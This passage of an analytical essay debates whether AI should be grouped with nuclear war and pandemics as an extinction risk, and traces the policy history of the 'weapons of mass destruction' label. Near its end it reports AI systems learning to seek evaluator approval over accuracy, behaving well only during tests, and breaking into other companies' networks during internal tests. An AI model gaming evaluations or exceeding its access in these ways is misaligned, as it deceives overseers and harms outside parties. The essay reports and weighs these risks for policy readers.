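Opinion in Washington was also unsettled. In 2025, a commentary from the think tank Brookings welcomed policymakers' move away from existential risk at that year's Paris summit but insisted that they still needed to understand the threat. By September 2026, Brookings was asking scholars from across the institution, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* Someone could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The same month, in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Brookings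 experts Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

The security experts Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accept that AI is urgent but object to the picture that the words "nuclear war" bring to mind. They write in the opening of Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024, that comparisons of AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack go back to an early Cold War picture of the danger and ignore what people learned later.

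Scientists later learned that many of the deaths might come slowly. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight. The cooling would ruin harvests, and famine could then kill people in countries that no bomb had hit. Nobody knows exactly how severe this nuclear winter would be, because that depends on how much burns, how long the soot stays up and how governments share the remaining food. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI disrupts global systems in a similar way, through disinformation that makes people distrustful, social media algorithms that polarize them, and masses of synthetic media that weaken democratic debate.

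Sudden and slow harms need different defenses. Defense against a missile launch depends almost entirely on preventing one event, while a slow disaster has to pass through a chain of many links. If the chain has five links, and each has a 1 in 2 chance of passing the damage on, the damage gets through the whole chain 1 time in 32. Halving the chance at any one link cuts that to 1 in 64. Officials therefore have several places to intervene, and they can still limit the harm after the damage has begun.

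Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack warn that people who equate AI with a nuclear attack may repeat the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. A government that sees total safety and total destruction as the only possible outcomes has little reason to value partial measures and a strong reason to get ahead of its rivals. Officials who thought about AI this way might consider banning it or racing to build it first, and neglect damage short of extinction.

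Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who controls them. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors control, with AI, which spreads quickly among states, companies and other groups and is used in many fields at once.

Supporters of the grouping can accept most of this. Nuclear winter is part of the danger of nuclear war, so comparing AI to it keeps AI on the same list. The extinction statement also names pandemics, which spread from person to person over months. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack object to an analogy more than to a category. Supporters do dispute that gradual means slow. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, progress is continuous but extremely fast, and the group compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but very steep. The nuclear-winter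 comparison also needs more evidence about scale, because famine after a nuclear war could kill vast numbers of people and it is much less clear that distrust and polarization could.

### Who gains from the warnings

People have accused the AI industry of profiting from fear since at least 2023, when New Lines Magazine published *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. One version of the charge is that warnings serve as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful and investors pay for powerful products. Lazar and colleagues made another version, writing that the executives who signed the extinction statement had proposed regulations that would cement their own power. They compared the executives to Prometheus, who brought people fire in Greek myth, but said the executives also wanted to profit from the fire and serve as the firefighters.

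Grouping AI with nuclear weapons makes it seem equally powerful and suggests that only a few closely supervised organizations should have it.

The charge about rules returned when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He asked for laws that would make the leading AI companies assess their risks, admit outside testers and evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Governments would gain the power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, which it can do through fixed costs. If safety assessments cost every company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of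 its revenue on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20 percent.

How far Sacks's charge applies depends on who has to comply. The AI Futures Project replies that most proposed safety laws include exceptions to protect open-source projects. Amodei's plan covers the leading companies, including Anthropic, so it would place little burden on a small firm until that firm tried to catch up. The charge therefore applies most to well-funded latecomers.

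Many of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Angela Kane and Bill McKibben, who signed the extinction statement, do not run AI companies, and Coxon gave up his job. Lifland, who is also outside the companies, considers Amodei's plan too weak and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. None of this shows that Amodei is sincere. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), longtime AI researcher Goertzel doubts Amodei's motives and explains them partly by self-deception.

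Executives' self-interest is a reason to discount what they say, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that Amodei, Altman and Musk may be serving themselves but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Company leaders have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to understate it, since they want investors to find their products powerful and customers to find them safe. In the *Challenger* case, the managers with a schedule to keep played down the danger.

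Suspicion of the companies doesn't settle the policy question. Sacks used it to argue against new rules, while Lazar and colleagues wanted more democratic control over AI. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues for making AI companies decide in the public interest. If executives do put their companies first, that seems a better argument for outside control than for leaving them alone.

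### The comparison with Covid

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, the American writer Michael Lind (2026) argues that fear leads to rushed regulation, which is bad regulation, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and agrees with Trump on little else, both reached roughly this view in September 2026. Khan pointed out that law enforcers can already charge companies for releasing dangerous or defective products.

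Lind also writes that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with separate uses in defense, commerce, communications and medicine. This is a serious objection to the grouping, because nuclear war and pandemics are kinds of disaster, while AI is a technology. Listing them together encourages people to write a single law covering every use of AI.

Covid shows how an emergency can make mistakes harder to correct. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, published by the Brownstone Institute, which opposed lockdowns, explains that when governments act to prevent a catastrophe, officials can describe failures as necessities and justify secrecy as security. They then get less of the feedback that would normally expose an error. Kapoor and Narayanan's May essay gives the clearest examples of hasty technology law. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have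 made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online, though Congress eventually passed a narrower version. In the same period, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Other critics treat AI as the latest in a long line of false alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists predictions of famine and overpopulation that proved wrong, along with a commentator's 2019 warning of a coming pandemic that would rapidly kill tens of millions. The article puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million over three years, which is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. Ord's figure of more than 25 million is in line with estimates that include unreported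 deaths, and by that count the 2019 warning was about right. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* says that elites have panicked over every new technology since the printing press, "yet the world still turns". This record is good evidence about ordinary scares but weak evidence about extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of it.

The AI Futures Project draws the opposite lesson from Covid. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. The "growthers" extrapolated the rise in infections and expected a global pandemic. The "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time, although they couldn't say exactly what would stop the virus. Cowen wasn't sure who was right but leaned toward the growthers. The AI Futures Project admits that other scares, such as the one over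 Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, and asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

The two lessons from Covid are compatible, because one concerns the weeks before a disaster and the other the months after it starts. The existing law that Lind relies on suits harms that leave someone to sue or prosecute, but it suits extinction badly, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2002. The uses of AI are also less separate than Lind suggests. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says that such use has mostly bypassed hospitals. A fault in one model could therefore affect medicine, law and government at once.

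Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that fail to build up defenses in calm periods to end up with emergency measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Anyone who fears a panicked response to AI therefore has reason to want some of the money for defenses spent early.

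## The case for treating AI as a cause of the other risks

Defenders and critics of the grouping mostly treat AI as one more danger and disagree about whether it belongs on the list. People who hold the third position think AI makes nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers more likely or faster, even if no machine ever escapes human control. On this view, listing AI beside nuclear war is a bit like listing drunk driving beside car crashes. Adding the two totals counts some deaths twice, and the list doesn't show that one leads to the other.

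Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an early academic version of this case in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They took the term "risk factor" from Ord, who uses it for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it is not such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity might survive but which could push the countries fighting it toward nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI could already be a risk factor because it shifts power among states, companies and citizens and degrades the information people rely on. They acknowledged that AI could also help people deal with these dangers but did not try to estimate the net effect.

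The main current source for this argument is the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945. Its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes how fast existing risks develop and how they interact, and "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk". The federation reached this view after 18 months of meetings with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence and paid for the work.

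In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists explains that governments have long managed such dangers one at a time, with a treaty on nuclear proliferation, another on chemical weapons, and specialists for each. It analyzes risk with a formula common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability is the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the resulting damage. Polio vaccination, for example, cut vulnerability enough to reduce the overall risk steeply, even though the virus survived. AI may raise all three factors by giving attackers better tools, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. Because the formula multiplies the factors, raising each by half would more than triple the risk (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4). The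 federation warns against taking the formula literally, because attackers adapt to defenses and so the factors affect one another.

### From a false report to a nuclear crisis

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how this could happen with nuclear weapons. According to Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command used a large language model during the war with Iran to produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report circulated in the US military, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation when they found that the model had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", according to The Straits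 Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

People made every decision in this case, and they also caught the error. But putting a person in charge is less of a safeguard than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer more than it deserves. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this tendency is strongest when people are short of time, have too much information and face high stakes, conditions typical of a military crisis. Analysts who rely on AI for years may also lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Some make the opposite error and ignore a system when it is right, usually because it has been wrong before.

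The risk depends heavily on how well reports are checked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts send commanders 100 alarming reports a year, 1 in 100 is false, and checkers catch 99 percent of the false ones. A false report then gets through about once a century. If chatbots let analysts write ten times as many reports with the same error rate, and the hurried checkers catch only 90 percent of the false ones, one gets through about every year. But if AI also improved the checking, so that only 1 in 1,000 false reports got through, the rate would return to about once a century.

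If a false report gets through, a leader must decide how to respond. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up spirals of escalation and overload decision-makers with information during a crisis. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied one such blind spot, psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so one person's blind spots matter a great deal.

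Nuclear deterrence assumes that leaders with clear information will see that the costs of an attack outweigh the benefits. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites decades of psychological research that casts doubt on this, and warns that misleading comparisons between options can affect the choice. A limited nuclear strike may seem moderate next to an all-out one but extreme next to a blockade. An AI system that drafts the list of options could therefore influence the decision without making it. The article argues against careless use of decision-support software, but also recommends building systems that allow for the limits of human thinking.

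The other side then has to interpret what it sees, perhaps with its own AI and just as little time. In an article promoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' March newsletter (2026), Lin described three hypothetical crises in which AI could contribute to nuclear escalation: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one after a NATO exercise in Europe. Such crises are also hard for AI because, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out, it learns mostly from peacetime data, which differ from crisis data.

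Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests extending that promise to all nuclear-armed states. But the promise covers only the last step on the path to nuclear war, so it wouldn't apply to the analyst who asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo.

Many people fear that an AI will launch nuclear missiles on its own. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers), the security analyst Peter W. Singer argues that this fear distracts from more likely dangers. The fear may come partly from an experiment at King's College London, in which three commercial AI models played the leaders of nuclear-armed countries in a Cold War-style standoff. According to Transcend (2026), the models used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, although the researchers had not told them to escalate or to win at all costs.

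The experiment is weak evidence about real crises. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the researchers added random accidents that could only make a player's move more aggressive. These accidents began only after a game reached the nuclear threshold on the researchers' scale, so they can't explain how the games got that far, but they may have made the outcomes worse. Also, no government is known to let a chatbot act as head of state. The result would matter most if officials asked similar models for advice.

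In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) considered AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons much more dangerous than autonomous weapons. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people in several regions within a few years. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to do this soon because of the cost of producing enough of them, but they outlined six ways that AI could lead to nuclear escalation. The difference makes sense because nuclear warheads already exist, and a mistake would only have to set them off. Their judgment on autonomous weapons may be out of date, since the war in Ukraine has accelerated the development of autonomous drones.

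The ship incident is easy to exaggerate. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, has some grounds to complain that the technology industry worries about rogue AI while ignoring an error that people made under ordinary supervision. But Biddle also writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required American forces to board the ship, China to fight back, the fighting to turn nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone, which Ord found no known way for present arsenals to do. Biddle conflates the likelihood of a naval incident with the severity of extinction, and critics find a similar conflation in grouping AI with nuclear war and pandemics.

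### Counting the same deaths twice

A nuclear war that began with a chatbot's mistake would belong under both "AI" and "nuclear war". Suppose that 40 of 1,000 possible versions of this century contain a catastrophic nuclear war, and that an AI error sets off the war in 10 of those 40. In another 10 versions, AI causes a different kind of catastrophe. A forecaster would correctly put AI at 20 in 1,000 and nuclear war at 40 in 1,000. These add up to 60, but only 50 versions contain a catastrophe, because the 10 nuclear wars set off by AI are counted twice.

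Both figures are right, because each of the 10 shared wars needs both a warhead and an AI error, and removing either would prevent it. But using the figures to divide a budget can lead to mistakes. An official who gives AI a third of the money, in proportion to 20 and 40, might spend it all on research into controlling superintelligent machines, which could do nothing to prevent the shared wars that make up half of AI's figure. Nuclear specialists might regard chatbots as outside their field. An official who asked how many catastrophes each project would prevent would avoid both mistakes, since better checks on AI-written intelligence would count once, whichever office paid for them.

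The same overlap exists in biology. The Federation of American Scientists observes that a system that helps a researcher analyze biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. Ord left unclear whether his 1 in 10 for AI includes people misusing an obedient machine. If it does, some engineered pandemics count toward both that figure and his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

### How official lists handle the overlap

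The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) comes closest to the third position. It starts from a catalog of 302 hazards and identifies ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It leaves AI off the ten and puts it with climate change in a separate group of processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards. This avoids counting the same war twice, but it leaves no place on the list for a catastrophe that AI causes alone.

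RAND's 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security treats AI both as a risk of its own and as a cause of other risks. AI has its own chapter alongside those on nuclear war and pandemics. That chapter covers AI's part in nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, as well as the disruption of governments, economies and infrastructure, and the disempowerment of humanity. Readers can therefore see how AI contributes to the other risks and what AI risk would remain without those links, though adding the assessment's six risks together would still count some of the risk twice. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, told a RAND panel that AI might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" and that he worried less about a sudden event than about harms that accumulate.

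Britain sorts risks partly by how quickly they arrive. Its National Risk Register focuses on acute risks, which are distinct events, such as a pandemic, that call for an emergency response. The 2023 edition listed AI among the chronic risks, which build up over a longer time, but acknowledged that AI could affect acute risks too. In 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. This arrangement suits AI as a condition that gradually makes emergencies more likely better than it suits a sudden event, such as the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face.

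Some organizations now treat the connection between AI and other risks as a danger in itself. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) lists the military use of AI alongside weapons of mass destruction and says that such risks cannot be handled in "isolated silos". In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican warned that an "AI-nuke nexus" was eroding human control (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, *AI for peace*, 2026).

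### What a multiplier leaves out

If AI only multiplied other dangers, it would be harmless in a world without them. Many researchers think it would not be. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in Science, names an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI as a risk in addition to malicious use. A fuller sum would therefore be:

total risk = (nuclear risk × AI's effect on it) + (pandemic risk × AI's effect on it) + other risks + loss of control

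The pure multiplier view sets the last term to zero, but the Federation of American Scientists devotes part of *Converging Risks* to AI as a possible threat in its own right. It describes how ordinary weaknesses could produce such a threat. Developers train AI on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as high ratings from evaluators, and a system may learn to win approval instead of being accurate. It may also learn to recognize tests and behave well only during them. Companies then give it tools, data and permissions, because it is of little use without them, even though nobody can check whether it is trustworthy.

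Some evidence supports part of this account. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their systems broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it, and thinks they are not evidence about whether software can have bad intentions. Biddle may be right, but the software did something nobody had asked for, and no malicious person had to be involved. The incidents therefore don't fit a model in which AI only amplifies what people set out to do, though they were far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

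How much the omission matters depends on the size of the last term. People who accept Ord's odds will think it outweighs all the others combined, while those who expect AI to remain a normal technology will think it small and the third position nearly complete. Both groups could use a list that replaced "AI" with "loss of control over AI" and counted AI-triggered wars and pandemics under war and pandemics, so that each catastrophe appeared once. But nuclear and public health officials would then have to understand AI well enough to deal with their share of the risk, and the Federation of American Scientists makes technical expertise and coordination across agencies the foundation of its recommendations.

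## What the category of weapons of mass destruction did to policy

Governments have used "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) as a single category since the 1940s, so its history shows how a shared name can affect policy on different dangers. The name has had less effect on the main treaties, which cover each kind of weapon separately, than on things such as threats of retaliation, forecasts and criminal charges.

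### Where the category came from

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. In a detailed history of the phrase, Seth Carus of the US National Defense University traced it to an address by the Archbishop of Canterbury at Christmas 1937. The archbishop was referring to the wars in Spain and China, where aircraft were bombing cities with ordinary explosives.

The category entered diplomacy in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, when President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war and helped draft the declaration, wanted the wider wording so that it would cover biological weapons. The category began as a way to keep diplomats from forgetting a less familiar danger, and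 many people now list AI beside nuclear war for the same reason.

The United Nations then had to divide the work between two commissions. Its Atomic Energy Commission dealt with atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and its Commission for Conventional Armaments dealt with all other weapons. In 1948 the second commission defined weapons of mass destruction to establish which weapons it did not have to discuss. The definition covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". Because the definition only served to divide the work, the commission did not have to decide whether the listed weapons were equally dangerous.

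In *Farewell to WMD*, a critique of the term "weapons of mass destruction", Enemark (2011) reports that people almost always used it to mean only nuclear weapons until about the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Use of the term then spread quickly. President Clinton's 1998 National Security Strategy used "WMD" 31 times. In October 2002 a journalist counted about 250 New York Times articles from the previous month that contained the full phrase. The abbreviation appeared in 1,069 of the paper's stories in 2003, the year of the Iraq invasion, and in 632 in 2004.

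The number of definitions grew as the term spread. By 2006 Carus had found over 40, and a later edition of the survey lists more than 50 official ones. The most common definition covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Broader ones add radiological weapons (giving the acronym CBRN), then high explosives, then means of mass disruption such as cyberattacks. Some definitions don't list weapon types and instead include anything that can kill large numbers of people.

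In 2005 the Pentagon's dictionary allowed high explosives to count as WMD. Read literally, that definition put large conventional bombs in the same class as nuclear warheads, and an office ordered to combat WMD could not have told where its job ended. In *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, Franklin (2019), an Army major, quotes a later Pentagon definition that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Franklin warns that officials who treat WMD, CBRN and similar terms as synonyms may mislead emergency workers and politicians about what the country's defenses can do.

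### Unequal weapons under one name

Enemark objects mainly that these weapons differ greatly in how destructive they are. This table gives death tolls from Enemark's article, including some from conventional bombing for comparison.

| Event | Weapon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, one night in March 1945 | Incendiary bombs | about 100,000 |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | One nuclear bomb | 68,000 |
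| Hamburg, one week in 1943 | Ordinary bombs | about 50,000 |
| Dresden, two days in 1945 | Ordinary bombs | about 25,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical and ordinary munitions | up to 5,000 |
| Soviet military site, 1979 | Accidental release of anthrax | about 70 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Nerve agent | 13 |
| Letters in the United States, 2001 | Anthrax | 5 |

The Hiroshima figure is at the low end, and estimates that count deaths up to the end of 1945 are about twice as high. Even so, several of the deadliest attacks here used weapons outside the category. The nuclear bomb differed in that a single aircraft dropped it, while the attack on Tokyo took hundreds, and people in Hiroshima had no time to react.

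Chemical weapons fit the category least well. On the Western Front in the First World War, only 2 to 3 percent of soldiers injured by gas died, and gas caused less than 1 percent of battle deaths. Enemark calls any comparison of chemical with nuclear weapons "risible". That judgment rests on attacks on soldiers, one town and a subway, because nobody has used chemical weapons on a large scale against a big city. But people in a city could at least put on masks or leave.

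Biological weapons are harder to place. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that an anthrax attack on a city the size of Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. The top of that range exceeded the office's highest estimate for a one-megaton hydrogen bomb, 1.9 million. Officials and scholars later cited the comparison many times, typically without the warning that the figures came from "somewhat arbitrary assumptions".

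Enemark concludes that a biological attack is very unlikely to be as bad as a nuclear one, and that the term WMD draws attention to the worst case, which is also the least likely. The second point is sound, since the term covers both an engineered plague and the salmonella that a cult in Oregon put on salad bars in 1984, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. But the first point depends too much on a short record of past attacks, mostly with agents that do not spread from person to person. Covid-19, which nobody designed to kill, has killed far more people than any nuclear bomb. Ord's odds reverse Enemark's ranking, while the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament support it.

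### Deterrence, defense and non-proliferation

Grouping nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under one name makes it easier to threaten the same punishment for using any of them. In 2002 the US government reserved the right to respond to a WMD attack with "all of our options", which implied that it might use nuclear weapons against a country that had used chemical ones. India adopted an explicit version of this threat in 2003. President Jacques Chirac of France hinted at it in 2006, and in 2010 the Obama administration left open the possibility of such a response against some countries.

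Enemark doubts that such threats work. A government can only retaliate if it knows who attacked, and a biological attack goes unnoticed until people fall ill days or weeks later. Although the anthrax letters of 2001 came with notes, American investigators took seven years to identify a suspect they were ready to charge. Retaliation might also be grossly out of proportion, because some biological and chemical agents rarely kill anyone.

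Governments that talk this way may also make the lesser weapons more attractive. Enemark cites the nuclear policy specialists George Perkovich and Scott Sagan, who feared that leaders would value chemical weapons more if the great powers kept describing them as massively destructive. Iraq's government exploited the category's vagueness during the 1991 Gulf War. Its ambassador to the United Nations promised that Iraq would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used weapons of mass destruction, then added that continued heavy bombing with ordinary explosives might count.

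Reichart (2001) argued in *Adversary Use of NBC Weapons* that the term WMD reinforced American strategists' view of chemical and biological arms as weapons of last resort, which a government would save until its own survival was at stake. Reichart called an enemy's use of such arms a neglected challenge. The same label could therefore lead officials both to exaggerate what chemical weapons do and to underestimate how early in a war an enemy might use them.

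Governments have a reason to threaten chemical attackers with nuclear retaliation that doesn't depend on the WMD label. Most countries have promised to give up chemical and biological weapons, so they can't respond to such an attack in kind. The strategists Malcolm Davis and Colin Gray point out that without the nuclear option, these countries could respond only with conventional weapons. India's doctrine mentions biological and chemical weapons by name, which suggests that governments would make these threats even without the term WMD. The label mainly lets them do so without explaining why a chemical attack deserves a nuclear response.

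The category also fits emergency planning poorly. Many armed forces keep specialist units for all WMD attacks, but these units are really useful only after a chemical attack, when they can detect the substance, clean up and treat the injured. They might disarm a nuclear device before it went off, but they could do little afterward. After a secret biological attack, the response depends first on doctors and nurses noticing an unusual cluster of illness. Health investigators in Oregon studied the salad bar outbreak at length without finding its source, which an unrelated criminal inquiry uncovered more than a year later.

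Non-proliferation gives Enemark's best example of copying the wrong rules. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to intercept shipments of WMD and related materials. That suits nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs rare materials that governments can track. Biological agents are different in almost every respect that matters here:

- Nearly all of them occur in nature, and countless laboratories around the world hold samples.
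- They move about in small quantities that nobody could track.
- Scientists are getting better at making microorganisms from scratch, so a weapon maker may not need a shipment at all.

Much of the danger in biology lies in what individual scientists know. In 2009 five members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board complained about the "nuclearization of biology". Marc Ostfield thought that nuclear-style controls produced only "an illusion of security", which could be worse than an obvious gap because officials would stop looking for something better.

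The main treaties suggest that the label played a limited role in this. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have their own treaty, and negotiators did not copy the nuclear rules wholesale. International inspectors check chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States withdrew from talks on giving it a verification system. The interception scheme came later, and officials extended it to biological weapons when they could have written a new one.

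The label also affected bargaining. In 2004 President Bashar Assad of Syria offered to destroy his country's chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear arsenal. Enemark thinks the exchange sounded fair only because both sides' weapons were called weapons of mass destruction. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus and under the threat of American air strikes, even though Israel had kept its nuclear arsenal.

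### The attack that was due by the end of 2013

In December 2008, a congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk* (WMD Commission, 2008). The commissioners wrote that unless the world acted urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one, according to *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says* (Kellerhals, 2008), written for the US government's news service.

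The WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) repeated the forecast on the grounds that terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, they had the organization to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. The director of national intelligence had endorsed the forecast within a month. But several specialists at a counterterrorism conference covered in ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) doubted that the risk was so high.

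Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the number in the forecast came from a government estimate. Under that estimate, the attack might be a "single letter bomb" that killed one or several people, or an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or it might not happen at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a poisoned letter or similar attack by the end of 2013 was 55 percent, and the chance of an attack that killed thousands was 1 percent. The commission's sentence would then be true, but almost entirely because of the smaller attacks. A reader who took "mass destruction" to mean thousands of dead would overestimate the chance of such an attack more than fiftyfold.

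Graham and Talent made the same leap. In January 2010 they wrote that the attack likely to come within a very few years would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". This is clearly conflation, because it attaches the probability of a small attack to the harm of an enormous one. Graham's defense was that the anthrax letters had killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. This is a fair reason to take small attacks seriously, though much of the cost came from panic and the investigation.

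Whether the forecast came true depends on how its terms are defined. No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon before 2014. But in April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, apparently to frame an enemy. Nobody died, and it is arguable whether that was terrorism. The same month, two brothers killed three people at the Boston Marathon with pressure-cooker bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction.

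The forecast's opening condition, "unless the world community acts decisively", makes it even harder to test, since the commission could have credited any years without an attack to good policy. That would have been difficult to argue, because in 2010 Graham and Talent said the risk was still growing and found American preparations for a biological attack badly lacking. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had a much clearer target, since it would be easy to establish whether a tenth of humanity had died.

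The Arms Control Association noted that the forecast also drew more notice and criticism than the commission's recommendations, which included registering all high-security biological laboratories with the federal government. Jane Harman, who led a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time to "retire the fear card".

Yet the commission's 2010 report card graded biological and nuclear risks separately. Graham and Talent praised the Obama administration's grasp of the nuclear danger and criticized its preparations for a biological attack, where they wanted better detection, vaccines and medical supplies. They had also warned that a strategy for biology must involve more than "crossing out 'nuclear' and adding 'bio'". People who use a broad category can still give specific advice, and the trouble came when they reduced the category to one probability.

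### Carus's case for keeping the term

Carus thinks it is probably too late to abandon the term and that critics overstate its vagueness. Carus considers the 1948 definition clear, and diplomats relied on it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from putting nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar rule for the ocean floor. Carus finds it inconceivable that the negotiators thought the words could mean whatever anyone wanted.

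Enemark replies that neither treaty defines "weapons of mass destruction", and that the 1948 wording was deliberately vague so that it could cover weapons not yet invented. Other agreements list "nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" explicitly, so the term adds nothing to them. Enemark would replace the term with that list everywhere.

Carus has the stronger argument about the treaties. Enemark's list leaves out radiological weapons, which the 1948 definition includes, and under it a country could put some future weapon of equal power into orbit. The open clause in the 1948 definition is useful because it comes with a test, comparable destructive effect. The extinction statement's phrase "societal-scale risks" has no such test, so nobody can show that a newly proposed risk doesn't belong in the group.

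There is also a moral argument for the category. The philosopher Tony Coady observes that armies can use ordinary bombs without massacring civilians, whereas indiscriminate killing seems inherent in WMD. Calling chemical weapons less destructive might make them seem more acceptable. Enemark answers that people object to poisoning and infecting others because of the manner of death, and would still object whatever the weapons were called. That is plausible, since revulsion at poison gas is much older than the term WMD.

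Enemark also thought the term "weapons of mass destruction" could fall out of use, as "War on Terror" had. The 2010 National Security Strategy used it only six times and never used the abbreviation. But by then the term was also part of criminal law.

### From pipe bombs to fentanyl

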